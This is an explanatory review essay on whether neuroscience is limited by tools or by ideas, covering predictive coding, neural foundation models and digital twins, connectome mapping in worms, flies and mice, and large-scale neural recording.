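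The author names two exceptions, research on dopamine and research on how the parietal cortex contributes to decisions about what an animal perceives. In both, theories led to experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

In 2023, the author taught a course for graduate students in experimental neuroscience, who brought their own projects. Many of them thought "computation" meant the software they used to analyse data, rather than something a brain might do. The author gave up on having each student build a model and asked only for a clear theoretical question, which took most of the course. Afterwards, the students went back to much the same work as before. This is one teacher's experience, but others have also tried to bring experimentalists and theorists together. Anthony Zador describes his efforts to do so at COSYNE, an annual neuroscience meeting, in an essay in a collection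 from The Transmitter (2024).

### Which concepts are missing?

People who think the field lacks concepts have trouble saying which ones. According to the article on theorists and experimenters, researchers don't know what kinds of computation to look for. This describes the gap but doesn't supply the missing concepts. Krakauer and colleagues offer a method that works well for a clearly defined task, such as locating a sound, but it is less clear how to apply it to an animal doing many things at once.

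*Is Neuroscience Limited by Tools or Ideas?* gives a more specific answer, natural selection. Brains evolved to produce behaviour that helps animals survive and reproduce, yet most experiments use simple artificial tasks. Many laboratories study vision in mice because mice have good genetic tools, even though vision is not a mouse's main specialty. Its author hopes that researchers will eventually find mathematical principles behind the variety of nervous systems, much as mathematicians proved that every repeating wallpaper pattern has one of just 17 types of symmetry. But neuroscientists have long known about natural selection, and nobody has yet found such principles.

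It is also hard to say which behaviours count as natural. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) argues that rodents, humans and other generalists may have no definable native habitat or natural behaviour, because they adapt readily to different surroundings. He suggests studying which sequences of behaviour let animals survive and reproduce across a range of environments.

Critics can't be expected to describe a concept that nobody has thought of yet, but a general call for a new framework gives researchers much less to work with than a clear question does. In 1940, no biologist could have described the double helix, but many could have asked how genes copy themselves, a question the double helix later helped answer. Jeffress started from an equally clear question about sound.

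### Are there already general theories of the brain?

Some neuroscientists reply that the field does have general theories. One is predictive coding, which holds that higher areas of the brain continually predict the activity of lower ones, and that the lower areas send back mainly the errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built an influential model of this kind for the visual cortex in 1999. In simplified form, the error is

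e = x − Wr

where x is the activity in the lower area, r is the activity in the higher area, and W is a set of connection strengths that turns r into a prediction of x. The higher area adjusts r to make the error smaller, and over a longer period the network adjusts W as well.

Rao and Ballard used the model to explain why some visual neurons respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond their receptive field. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so a higher area can predict the middle of a long line from the parts on either side, leaving little error. A short line violates the prediction and produces a larger error. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback from their model, its error neurons kept responding to long lines.

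The British neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is much broader. An organism can survive only in a limited range of conditions, so it must avoid sensory input that would be very surprising for a creature of its kind. The surprise of an input s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of that input according to the organism's model of the world. Computing this directly is usually too difficult, but the organism can reduce a related quantity, the free energy:

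F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's beliefs about what caused its input are from the beliefs its model would justify. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. An organism can reduce F by revising its beliefs, which Friston identifies with perception, or by acting to change its input. In 2010, he presented the principle as a possible unified theory of the brain.

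Critics object that the principle is too flexible to test. An animal in a dark, silent room would receive very little surprising input, so it is unclear why animals do not seek out such rooms and stay there. Defenders answer that an animal expects to eat and explore, so staying in an empty room would surprise it. But a researcher who can choose an animal's expectations after observing its behaviour can explain almost anything it does. Friston accepts that no experiment could falsify the principle itself, and compares it to a general principle of physics. The free energy principle makes testable predictions only when researchers add specific assumptions about an animal and its brain.

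Predictive coding is easier to test because it implies that some neurons signal errors and respond less to input the brain has predicted. Experimenters have often found weaker responses to expected sights and sounds. But neurons also respond less to repeated stimuli, which are usually expected. To support predictive coding, an experiment has to separate expectation from repetition, for example by making a change of stimulus more predictable than a repeat.

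## The case for prediction before explanation

Some neuroscientists would rather not wait for a general theory, because the brain may not have one that people can grasp, a possibility that Lillicrap and Kording's comparison of the mature brain to Go also suggests. These neuroscientists want to train large artificial networks to predict neural activity and behaviour as accurately as possible, then use the networks or study them in place of the brain. This work might produce a compact theory, but it doesn't depend on finding one.

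### The bitter lesson

The argument comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power had been the most effective by a large margin. Chess is one of his examples. Many researchers tried to build a grandmaster's understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching an enormous number of moves. Sutton argued that methods that can use more computing keep improving as it gets cheaper, while built-in human knowledge helps at first but later gets in the way. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to see their own insights succeed.

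The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* applies this to neuroscience. Neural activity depends on an animal's history, its current state and events in many brain regions at once, and no experimenter can control all of these. A model fitted to one carefully controlled experiment is therefore likely to fail in the next. The essay predicts that large general models trained on recordings from many animals, species and tasks will outperform these specialized ones. According to the essay, there is no reason why neural data should be an exception to the trend in the rest of AI.

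Advocates of putting prediction first cite protein folding as their main precedent. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, and for decades nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shape from examples, without providing a short explanation of why a chain folds as it does. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

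The comparison shows that prediction can succeed where theory has stalled, but protein folding was a much tidier problem, with one kind of input and one kind of output, and biologists had spent decades depositing structures in a shared public archive. Neural recordings are much harder to combine, and many are never shared outside the laboratory that made them. The essay acknowledges this and calls for shared archives, pooled computing and professional engineers. According to The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together*, the first large models of the brain were possible only because parts of the field had already done the slow work of agreeing on data standards.

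### How to build a foundation model of neural activity

A foundation model is a large network that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a foundation model for the mouse visual cortex.

Mice watched videos with their heads held still but were free to run on a treadmill. Calcium imaging recorded thousands of neurons in each mouse while other instruments tracked its eyes, pupils and running. The network takes in the video and these behavioral measurements. One module uses eye position to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's viewpoint. Another turns running and pupil size into a description of the mouse's state, since visual neurons respond differently when a mouse is alert or moving.

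Both feed into the core, which contains most of the network's capacity and is the same for every mouse. At each moment and each location in the image, the core calculates 512 numbers that describe what is there and what has just happened. What the numbers stand for is learned in training rather than chosen by anyone.

The last module, the readout, turns these numbers into a prediction for each neuron. It assigns the neuron a location in the image, which serves as the centre of its receptive field, and 512 weights. In simplified form, the predicted activity is

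r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂

where h₁ to h₅₁₂ are the core's numbers at that location and w₁ to w₅₁₂ are the neuron's own weights. Training adjusts all the modules together to bring r closer to the recorded activity.

To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the core and fitted only the other modules to a short recording from that animal. They then tested the model on videos it had not been trained on and on different kinds of stimulus. Freezing the core greatly reduces the data needed from the new mouse. The core has already been trained on other mice, so the new recording only has to establish how each neuron's response depends on the core's output.

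A shared core can work only if activity in different brains has something in common. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* cites evidence that different animals show similar patterns of population activity when they perform the same movement or explore the same surroundings, even though no neuron in one brain matches a particular neuron in another.

### How well the mouse model predicts

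Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. They therefore divided the model's correlation by an estimate of what a perfect model would reach.

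Models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse for the typical neuron's score to pass 0.65, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with stimuli absent from all the training data, such as moving dots and noise patterns. For drifting striped patches, models with the core reached 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while the single-mouse models again needed more than an hour.

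A score of 0.65 is high for this field, but it means the model accounts for only about 42% (0.65²) of the variation in a typical neuron's activity that a perfect model could predict.

The results partly support the bitter lesson. Removing the module for eye position or the one for the animal's state reduced accuracy by less than 3%, and Wang and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the larger dataset. But design still mattered, since changing how the training program measured error made a difference of almost 10%.

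The readout weights also contained information about anatomy, which was not used in training. A simple classifier given only a neuron's weights picked the right one of 11 cell types 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

### More data and whole brains

If the bitter lesson holds for brains, larger models and datasets should keep improving predictions. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OmniMouse* with recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Their network can predict neural activity from video, from the animal's earlier activity, from other neurons or from any combination of these. It can also use neural activity to infer where the mouse is looking and how fast it is running.

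More data improved predictions on every task. Making the networks larger helped much less, and beyond 80 million parameters it barely improved predictions of neural activity. The table shows the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on single trials. Willeke and colleagues did not correct for noise, so these correlations are not comparable with the 0.65 above.

| Recording sessions | Parameters | Forecast from past activity | Forecast from past activity and video |
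|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 million | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 323 | 5 million | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 323 | 80 million | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 323 | 300 million | 0.25 | 0.34 |

This result fits the bitter lesson poorly. Sutton's argument depends on cheap computing, but these models are short of recordings, and recording capacity has grown slowly. Forty times as many sessions also produced only a fairly modest improvement. Willeke and colleagues suggest that richer data might eventually produce sudden new abilities, as they believe happened with language models, but so far this is only an analogy.

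Others have tried to forecast the activity of a whole brain. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a transparent larval zebrafish while it saw nine kinds of visual display over two hours. A competing model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must forecast the next 30 seconds.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared several networks with two simple rules. The first predicts that each neuron will continue at its recent average, and the second that it will repeat its average response to the same part of the display. The networks usually predicted better, but when they had to forecast 30 seconds ahead from only four seconds of activity, just 53 of 120 runs beat the second rule.

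Another result bears on the argument that a circuit's function lies in the relations among its neurons. Among networks that worked from each neuron's extracted activity, those that combined information across neurons did not clearly outperform those that forecast each neuron from its own past. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the information was there but the networks failed to use it. When the networks had only a few seconds of activity to work from, one that used the video of the brain directly did best. But according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), that network leaves out the body and doesn't model how sights produce activity or how activity moves the tail.

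Nobody knows how much forecasts could improve, because some neural activity is random and some depends on things the microscope does not record. Still, a clear score makes it easy to automate the search for better models, and no comparable score exists for how well a model helps people understand the fish. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that took about two and a half days to design a network for forecasting one step ahead. The network matched the error of the best human-designed one with 1/190 of the computing.

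### Experiments on a digital twin

Researchers call a sufficiently accurate model of a particular animal's neurons a digital twin. A mouse gets tired, and a recording session lasts about an hour, but researchers can test millions of images on the twin overnight. They can then look for surprising predictions and use their limited time with the animal to check them.

Wang and colleagues tried this with a classic measurement, orientation tuning. They showed moving noise patterns to three mice and to the mice's twins, which had trained only on natural videos. Among the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned in the twins, the preferred orientation typically differed by 4° between twin and animal. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, the typical difference was 7°.

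Researchers can also use a twin to find experiments that nobody would have designed by hand. In a procedure called an inception loop, a program repeatedly alters an image to find the one that should excite a chosen neuron most. The experimenters then show that image to the animal. If the neuron barely responds, the model is wrong about it. Researchers can still use a twin after the animal dies, which is why Wang and colleagues built one for the MICrONS project's mouse, whose brain tissue other researchers later sliced to map its wiring.

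But these twins reproduce neurons' responses without modeling the tissue that produces them. A researcher can delete a unit from the core, but no particular cell in the mouse corresponds to it, so the result does not predict the effect of a lesion. The training data also came from mice passively watching videos, so the twins may not predict well what the same neurons do when a mouse is hunting or finding its way home.

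### Whether one black box has replaced another

Serre and Pavlick (2025) warn in *From Prediction to Understanding* that neuroscientists may end up replacing the brain with a deep network that is about as complex and just as opaque. Pavlick, a computer scientist, made the same point in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), saying that "now there’s two things we don’t understand instead of one thing."

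Accurate prediction may be enough for some purposes. Serre and Pavlick expect accurate models to help with brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and with devices that restore walking after spinal injuries. In The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), Anthony Zador thinks the public would probably be satisfied with treatments developed without any understanding. He still considers understanding worth pursuing, because a theory compact enough to hold in one's head can apply to problems its inventors never considered.

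Defenders of the models reply that an artificial network is a much easier black box to study than the brain, since researchers have complete access to it. Researchers have found, for example, that adding a certain pattern to a language model's activations turns "good" into "bad", and that adding another turns "good" into the Spanish "bueno". Serre and Pavlick, who also see promise in this access, propose looking for similarly consistent patterns in human brain activity. Studying a network could suggest that experiment even if the brain turned out to work differently.

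Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, studied the units in Wang and colleagues' model much as a physiologist studies neurons, by showing them moving patterns. In the later part of the core, population activity separated the patterns much as it does in the mouse's visual cortex. The early layers were less lifelike and contained groups of units that responded strongly to everything, which have no counterpart in the retina. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin".

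Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight types of network on the same recordings from freely moving mice. Two of them predicted neural activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But a simple classifier using their internal activity to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had was right 78% of the time with one network and 61% with the other. Their prediction scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Better predictors did tend to contain more accessible information about orientation, so prediction accuracy is some guide to what information a network contains. Still, researchers who had built only one of these two networks could have mistaken its peculiarities for facts about the mouse, and they would need further experiments on the animal to find out.

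Researchers who look inside a model may also find no simple principle there. Zador describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, those forces implied a wrong law of gravity, which changed with the data they examined. The transformer had apparently learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues could recognize this as a failure because they had used Newton's law to generate the orbits. Neuroscientists who found such a patchwork in a model of the brain would not know whether the model had missed a simple law or the brain has none.

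## Does a complete wiring diagram reveal what a circuit computes?

The mouse models just described predict neural activity with units that correspond to no particular cell in the animal. A connectome, by contrast, shows the actual cells and synapses but none of their activity. Some researchers hope that a complete connectome will still reveal how a circuit works, as a radio's diagram would to an engineer. Boxuan Zhao, who maps connections in mouse brains, makes the more cautious claim in Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* that people cannot understand the function of a computer's processor without knowing its wiring. By this analogy, wiring could be necessary for understanding a circuit without being sufficient.

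### How researchers make a connectome

The largest map of a whole brain so far covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, including the brain and the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord). Together they take up about 0.08 cubic millimetres. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the map in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*.

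The team cut the preserved tissue into slabs. A beam of ions then shaved 8 nanometres at a time off each slab, and an electron microscope photographed each newly exposed surface. According to Berg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, seven microscopes took 13 months to produce 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels.

Software then joined the slabs and traced the neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) explains that the tracing program starts at a single point and finds all the other points that belong to the same object. Other programs located the synapses. The tracing program sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people have to proofread its work. Wrong merges are harder to fix than breaks. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Gerry Rubin, a senior member of the team, said the proofreaders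 asked for a "less greedy" version of the program. The proofreading took about 44 person-years.

The map is complete in that it includes essentially every neuron anyone could trace, but it does not include every synapse. In tests, about 18% of the connections the software reported were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Only 40% of the 312 million connections it reported link two proofread neurons. Most of the others end on tiny fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. This is why some accounts of the map give about 125 million connections and others more than 300 million.

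Zhao's group has developed a method that maps connections between neurons without electron microscopes. It gives each neuron a different RNA tag, which proteins carry to the cell's synapses. The researchers then isolate the synapses and sequence the tags to find which pairs occur together. They have used the method on more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse.

### From 302 neurons to 166,700

The first connectome was of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The laboratory that made it bought a huge computer for the purpose. After about two years, the researchers realized that the computer was far too weak and began tracing neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers. The map they published in 1986 still had a major gap in the wiring of the worm's nerve cord, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011).

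| Published | Tissue | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Nervous system of *C. elegans* | 302 | about 5,000, plus those onto muscles |
| October 2024 | Brain of a female fruit fly (FlyWire) | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| April 2025 | One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | about 60,000 excitatory neurons | about 500 million |
| September 2026 | Central nervous system of a male fruit fly | 166,700 | about 125 million |

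*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presents FlyWire, the first wiring diagram of a whole adult brain. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton added a single map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. The September map is the first of a male fly.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS map, which covers only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Many axons enter the mapped tissue from neurons outside it, so the map doesn't show where their signals come from. But researchers had already recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what neurons respond to with how they connect. They found that neurons with similar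 responses connect to each other more often than their positions alone would explain.

A wiring diagram of one animal also describes others of its species only approximately. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2024) compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses were nearly always present in both, but their strengths varied a surprising amount. One type of neuron involved in memory was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other.

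### What the map leaves out

Counting a connection's synapses gives only a rough estimate of its strength, and researchers can't always tell whether the connection excites or inhibits. In flies, software can often predict a neuron's transmitter from the images. But some neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, and the effect also depends on the receiving cell. The wiring diagram also doesn't show how quickly a neuron responds, how easily it fires, or how experience has changed its synapses.

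Neurons also release substances that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells the neurons do not touch. Many are neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Others are neuromodulators such as dopamine, which can change the strength of many synapses at once. A wiring diagram shows little or none of this signaling.

### One diagram, two behaviours

A circuit of two neurons is enough to show why this matters. Suppose neurons A and B inhibit each other and both receive a steady input of 10. Let a and b be their activity, and let w be the strength of the inhibition in each direction. Each neuron's activity moves gradually towards a target, which is its input minus the inhibition it receives, or zero if that would be negative:

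target for a = max(0, 10 − wb)

target for b = max(0, 10 − wa)

While both targets are above zero, the difference between them is w(a − b). If w is less than 1, the targets are closer together than the neurons' current activities, so any difference between the neurons shrinks. If w is greater than 1, the targets are further apart, and the difference grows until one neuron silences the other.

With w = 0.5, the circuit evens out its activity. Both neurons settle at 10/1.5, or about 6.7, and a brief extra input to A raises its activity only for a moment before both return to that level. With w = 2, the circuit stores which neuron last received a strong input. A strong enough extra input to A leaves A at 10 and B at 0 after the input ends, and they stay there until a strong input to B reverses them.

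Both circuits have the same wiring diagram. With 20 synapses in each direction, w would be 0.5 if each synapse contributed 0.025 and 2 if each contributed 0.1. A neuromodulator that made the synapses four times as strong could turn the first circuit into the second in the same animal.

A wiring diagram can still rule out some computations. If this one showed synapses from A to B but none from B to A, then A would always return to 10 after an extra input and B would settle accordingly, so the circuit could not store a memory in this way. Researchers who had the original diagram could tell which of the two circuits they had by briefly stimulating A and then recording only A.

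### Twenty million versions of a lobster's circuit

Real circuits have the same ambiguity. In lobsters and crabs, a few dozen neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drive the rhythmic movements of the stomach, and researchers have known most of their wiring for decades. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reduced part of this circuit to three model neurons. They simulated more than 20 million versions, varying the strength of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells.

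About 2% of the versions, or some 450,000, produced a rhythm within the range measured in lobsters. Some of these rhythms were almost indistinguishable even though the circuits had very different synapses and cells. Someone who knew both the wiring and the output therefore still could not tell how the circuit produced that output. The other 98% had the same basic wiring but did not produce a normal rhythm, so the wiring alone did not determine the output.

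In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cornelia Bargmann and Marder described a wiring diagram as a set of possible circuits, with the animal's chemical state determining which ones operate at a given time. Their reason was that neuromodulators can strengthen some connections, weaken others and even move a neuron from one rhythm to another. They did not argue against making connectomes, but said that researchers would also need to record activity and study neuromodulators.

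### Measuring signals in the worm

The worm allows a direct test because its wiring has long been available. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and calcium imaging to see which others responded. They did this in 113 worms and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head.

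They then built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts for the strength of connections and gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. The model also included indirect routes, since one neuron can affect another through several intermediaries.

Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons without one, and pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger ones. But the model predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than predicting the average response for every pair would have (its R² was below zero). Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without adding connections, improved the model's predictions, but they remained poor.

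Part of the reason was that neurons also signal outside synapses. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. These responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that appeared to communicate only outside synapses, some of them in less than a second.

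The measured responses were also better than the connectome at predicting which neurons would be active together when the worms were not being stimulated. This favours recording and stimulating neurons over mapping alone, but the result may overstate how poorly wiring predicts signalling in larger animals. Neuropeptides can spread quickly through a worm's tiny head, but may be slower or more local in a mammal's brain. The worms were immobilized and came from a genetically altered strain that normally moves much more slowly than wild worms. The model's assumptions about how neurons respond could also explain part of the poor fit. Even so, the worm has the oldest connectome and one of the simplest nervous systems, and its wiring did not come close to predicting how signals travel through it.

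### Adding a task to the wiring

Researchers have had more success with flies, partly by supplying information that the wiring lacks. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that part of the fly's visual system detects motion. They built an artificial network with one unit for each of 45,669 neurons and connected the units as in the fly. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if the wiring had also been unknown.

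They then trained the network to detect motion in film clips, adjusting only those 734 numbers. They trained it without recordings of neural activity, so they could test its predictions against experiments it had not been fitted to. Across the 50 versions they trained, the typical response correctly indicated whether a neuron prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the answer. The versions also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two best-known groups of motion-detecting neurons. Overall, the predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

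Lappalainen and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time to see what each contributed. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the network predicted light and dark preferences well but direction preferences poorly. With training but only rough wiring between cell types, it predicted neural activity poorly. For this circuit, the wiring was enough to predict the neurons' light and dark preferences, but researchers also needed to know the task to predict their direction preferences.

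Even the two together did not give a unique answer. In the fly, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. They did so in some trained versions, but in others they preferred downward motion or had no preference. Average task error was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference, so the correct group performed best by a very small margin. An experimenter could easily settle this by recording from T4c. Selecting the versions that matched this measurement also gave the right preferences for two of the neuron types that feed into T4c.

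The fly's wiring may also be unusually helpful because it is sparse, with each neuron connected to only a few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They copied a network's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, and trained the copy on the same task. The typical correlation between a neuron's activity in the original and in the copy was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did.

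The layout that evolution gave the fly may not be especially good for learning to see motion. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) found that the same fly network appeared to learn faster than a randomly wired one when both started from values already trained on the fly's wiring, but not when both started from the same untrained values. This is weak evidence about the fly, since the paper compared the networks after only five and ten training steps, but it shows how easily an unfair comparison can make wiring look special.

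### Simulating the whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used even less information. They simulated about 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire brain with a standard simplified model. Each spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses it receives from the spiking neuron, and the voltage drifts back towards rest between spikes. The researchers chose only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse, and took the rest from the connectome or earlier experiments.

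When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in all 100 simulations. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100, so the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

Shiu and colleagues also tested predictions on living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron in the feeding region one at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them did produce it. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Most of the types do not move the proboscis, so predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87%. Across all 164 predictions they could test, Shiu and colleagues report that 91% were correct, or 84% if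 this experiment is excluded.

Some of the predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. In another circuit, which makes the fly groom its antennae, two groups of touch neurons have 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate the cell, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and experiments confirmed this too. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, which would explain its weaker effect, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

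The model's failures correspond to information missing from a connectome. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so it cannot reproduce the effects of inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active. It also made wrong predictions about a neuron that seems to use neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding and grooming, where they already knew which sensory neurons to activate and which motor response to look for.

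### The fly's compass

For the fly's sense of direction, the theory came before the wiring diagram. Rats have neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction, even in darkness. In the mid-1990s, theorists proposed that such neurons behave as if they were arranged in a ring, with neighbours exciting each other and neurons further apart inhibiting each other. This arrangement, called a ring attractor, sustains a single "bump" of activity whose position represents the animal's heading. In this theory, updating the heading requires other neurons that push the bump one way when the animal turns left and the other way when it turns right.

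In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in the fly, in neurons that are physically arranged in a ring. The bump persisted in darkness and moved as the fly turned. Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested the theory in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). When they used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, the first one disappeared, as expected if distant neurons inhibit each other. Other experiments that year identified neurons that shift the bump during turns.

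Detailed wiring diagrams of the region followed in 2020 and 2021. They showed which cells supply the excitation and inhibition, and that the shifting neurons send their output slightly to one side of where they receive input, as the theory requires. The diagrams were valuable because researchers already had a specific mechanism to look for. They also added details the theory had left open, since a ring attractor can be built in several ways.

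### How many recordings fill the gaps

If wiring leaves several possibilities open, researchers need to know how much neural activity they must record to choose among them. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies this with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stands for the brain. The other, the student, has the same wiring but starts with different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. Training adjusts those values until the student reproduces the teacher's activity.

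Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained a "student" network to perform the same task as a "teacher" network with the same wiring, and found that the two could often perform it with different activity. But when they also trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons came to match as well. Matching a few neurons does not ensure that the rest will match when the wiring is unknown. The theory can also indicate which neurons would be most useful to record.

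Beiran and Litwin-Kumar apply the theory to the fly's heading circuit in a conference abstract. They add that the number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on how many neurons there are. The bump on the ring moves in such an orderly way that researchers can infer a lot about the other neurons from a few. If the activity of a much larger circuit is equally orderly, they might not need to record most of its neurons.

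This is encouraging for large brains, but the student has a major advantage over a neuroscientist because it follows the same kind of equations as its teacher. A real brain may contain signals that the equations leave out, such as the neuropeptides in the worm. Matching all of a circuit's activity also wouldn't by itself explain what the activity is for.

### What the record supports

People who think neuroscience needs more data can argue that a wiring diagram vastly reduces the number of possible explanations. Rubin told Ars Technica that theorists used to ask how a brain could work, without much to constrain their answers, and can now ask how a particular wiring diagram performs a known function. He considers this the biggest change connectomes have brought. Maps can also answer some questions without simulation. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory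 of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that differences between the male fly and earlier maps of females are concentrated in areas involved in decisions, while the neurons for sensing and movement are largely the same.

People who think the field is short of concepts can point out that researchers already knew what the successful circuits were for. Working out an unknown function from wiring would be a harder test. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) attempts this for six types of neuron in the fly's visual system, and predicts from their connections that they help detect shapes. Experiments could test this prediction, and confirming it would be strong evidence that wiring diagrams can reveal function, though Seung still relied on the idea of orientation tuning, which came from recordings in mammals.

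People who put prediction first can claim that the fly models predict well without a general theory of the brain. Unlike with the mouse's digital twin, researchers can also delete a unit in these models to predict what would happen if they silenced a particular cell. But similar performance on the task did not guarantee the same mechanism, a problem that also arises in explaining AI networks.

Researchers have begun to map the wiring and record the activity of the same whole brain. Google and its collaborators have released a preliminary dataset of this kind for a larval zebrafish, according to Januszewski and Jain. Researchers could use it to test whether the approach that worked for parts of the fly also works for an entire vertebrate brain.

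## Do larger recordings lead to simpler accounts?

Connectomes leave out neural activity, so researchers have to record it separately. Recording more neurons gives them more to explain, but it might also reveal patterns in population activity that are simpler than the behaviour of single cells. Over the past ten years, recordings have grown large enough to test this.

### From dozens of neurons to a million

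Older silicon probes and wire electrodes typically had 4 to 64 recording sites, as Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues note in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (2026). Neuropixels probes, which appeared about ten years ago, have many more. The first version has 960 sites along a narrow silicon shank and can record from 384 of them at a time, according to *Multiregion neuronal activity*. A shank often passes through several brain areas, so one probe can record from them all at once. A version for monkeys has 4,416 sites along 45 millimetres, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*.

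The newest version records from 1,536 sites at once. With two of these probes in each mouse, Chang and colleagues recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. They then looked for pairs of neurons, each in a different area, in which one neuron's past activity helped predict the other's activity. One session revealed more of these pairs than four simulated sessions with smaller probes and the same total number of recording sites. The smaller sessions missed every pair whose two neurons were in different sessions.

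Microscopes can record even more neurons, though with less precise timing. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex almost simultaneously.

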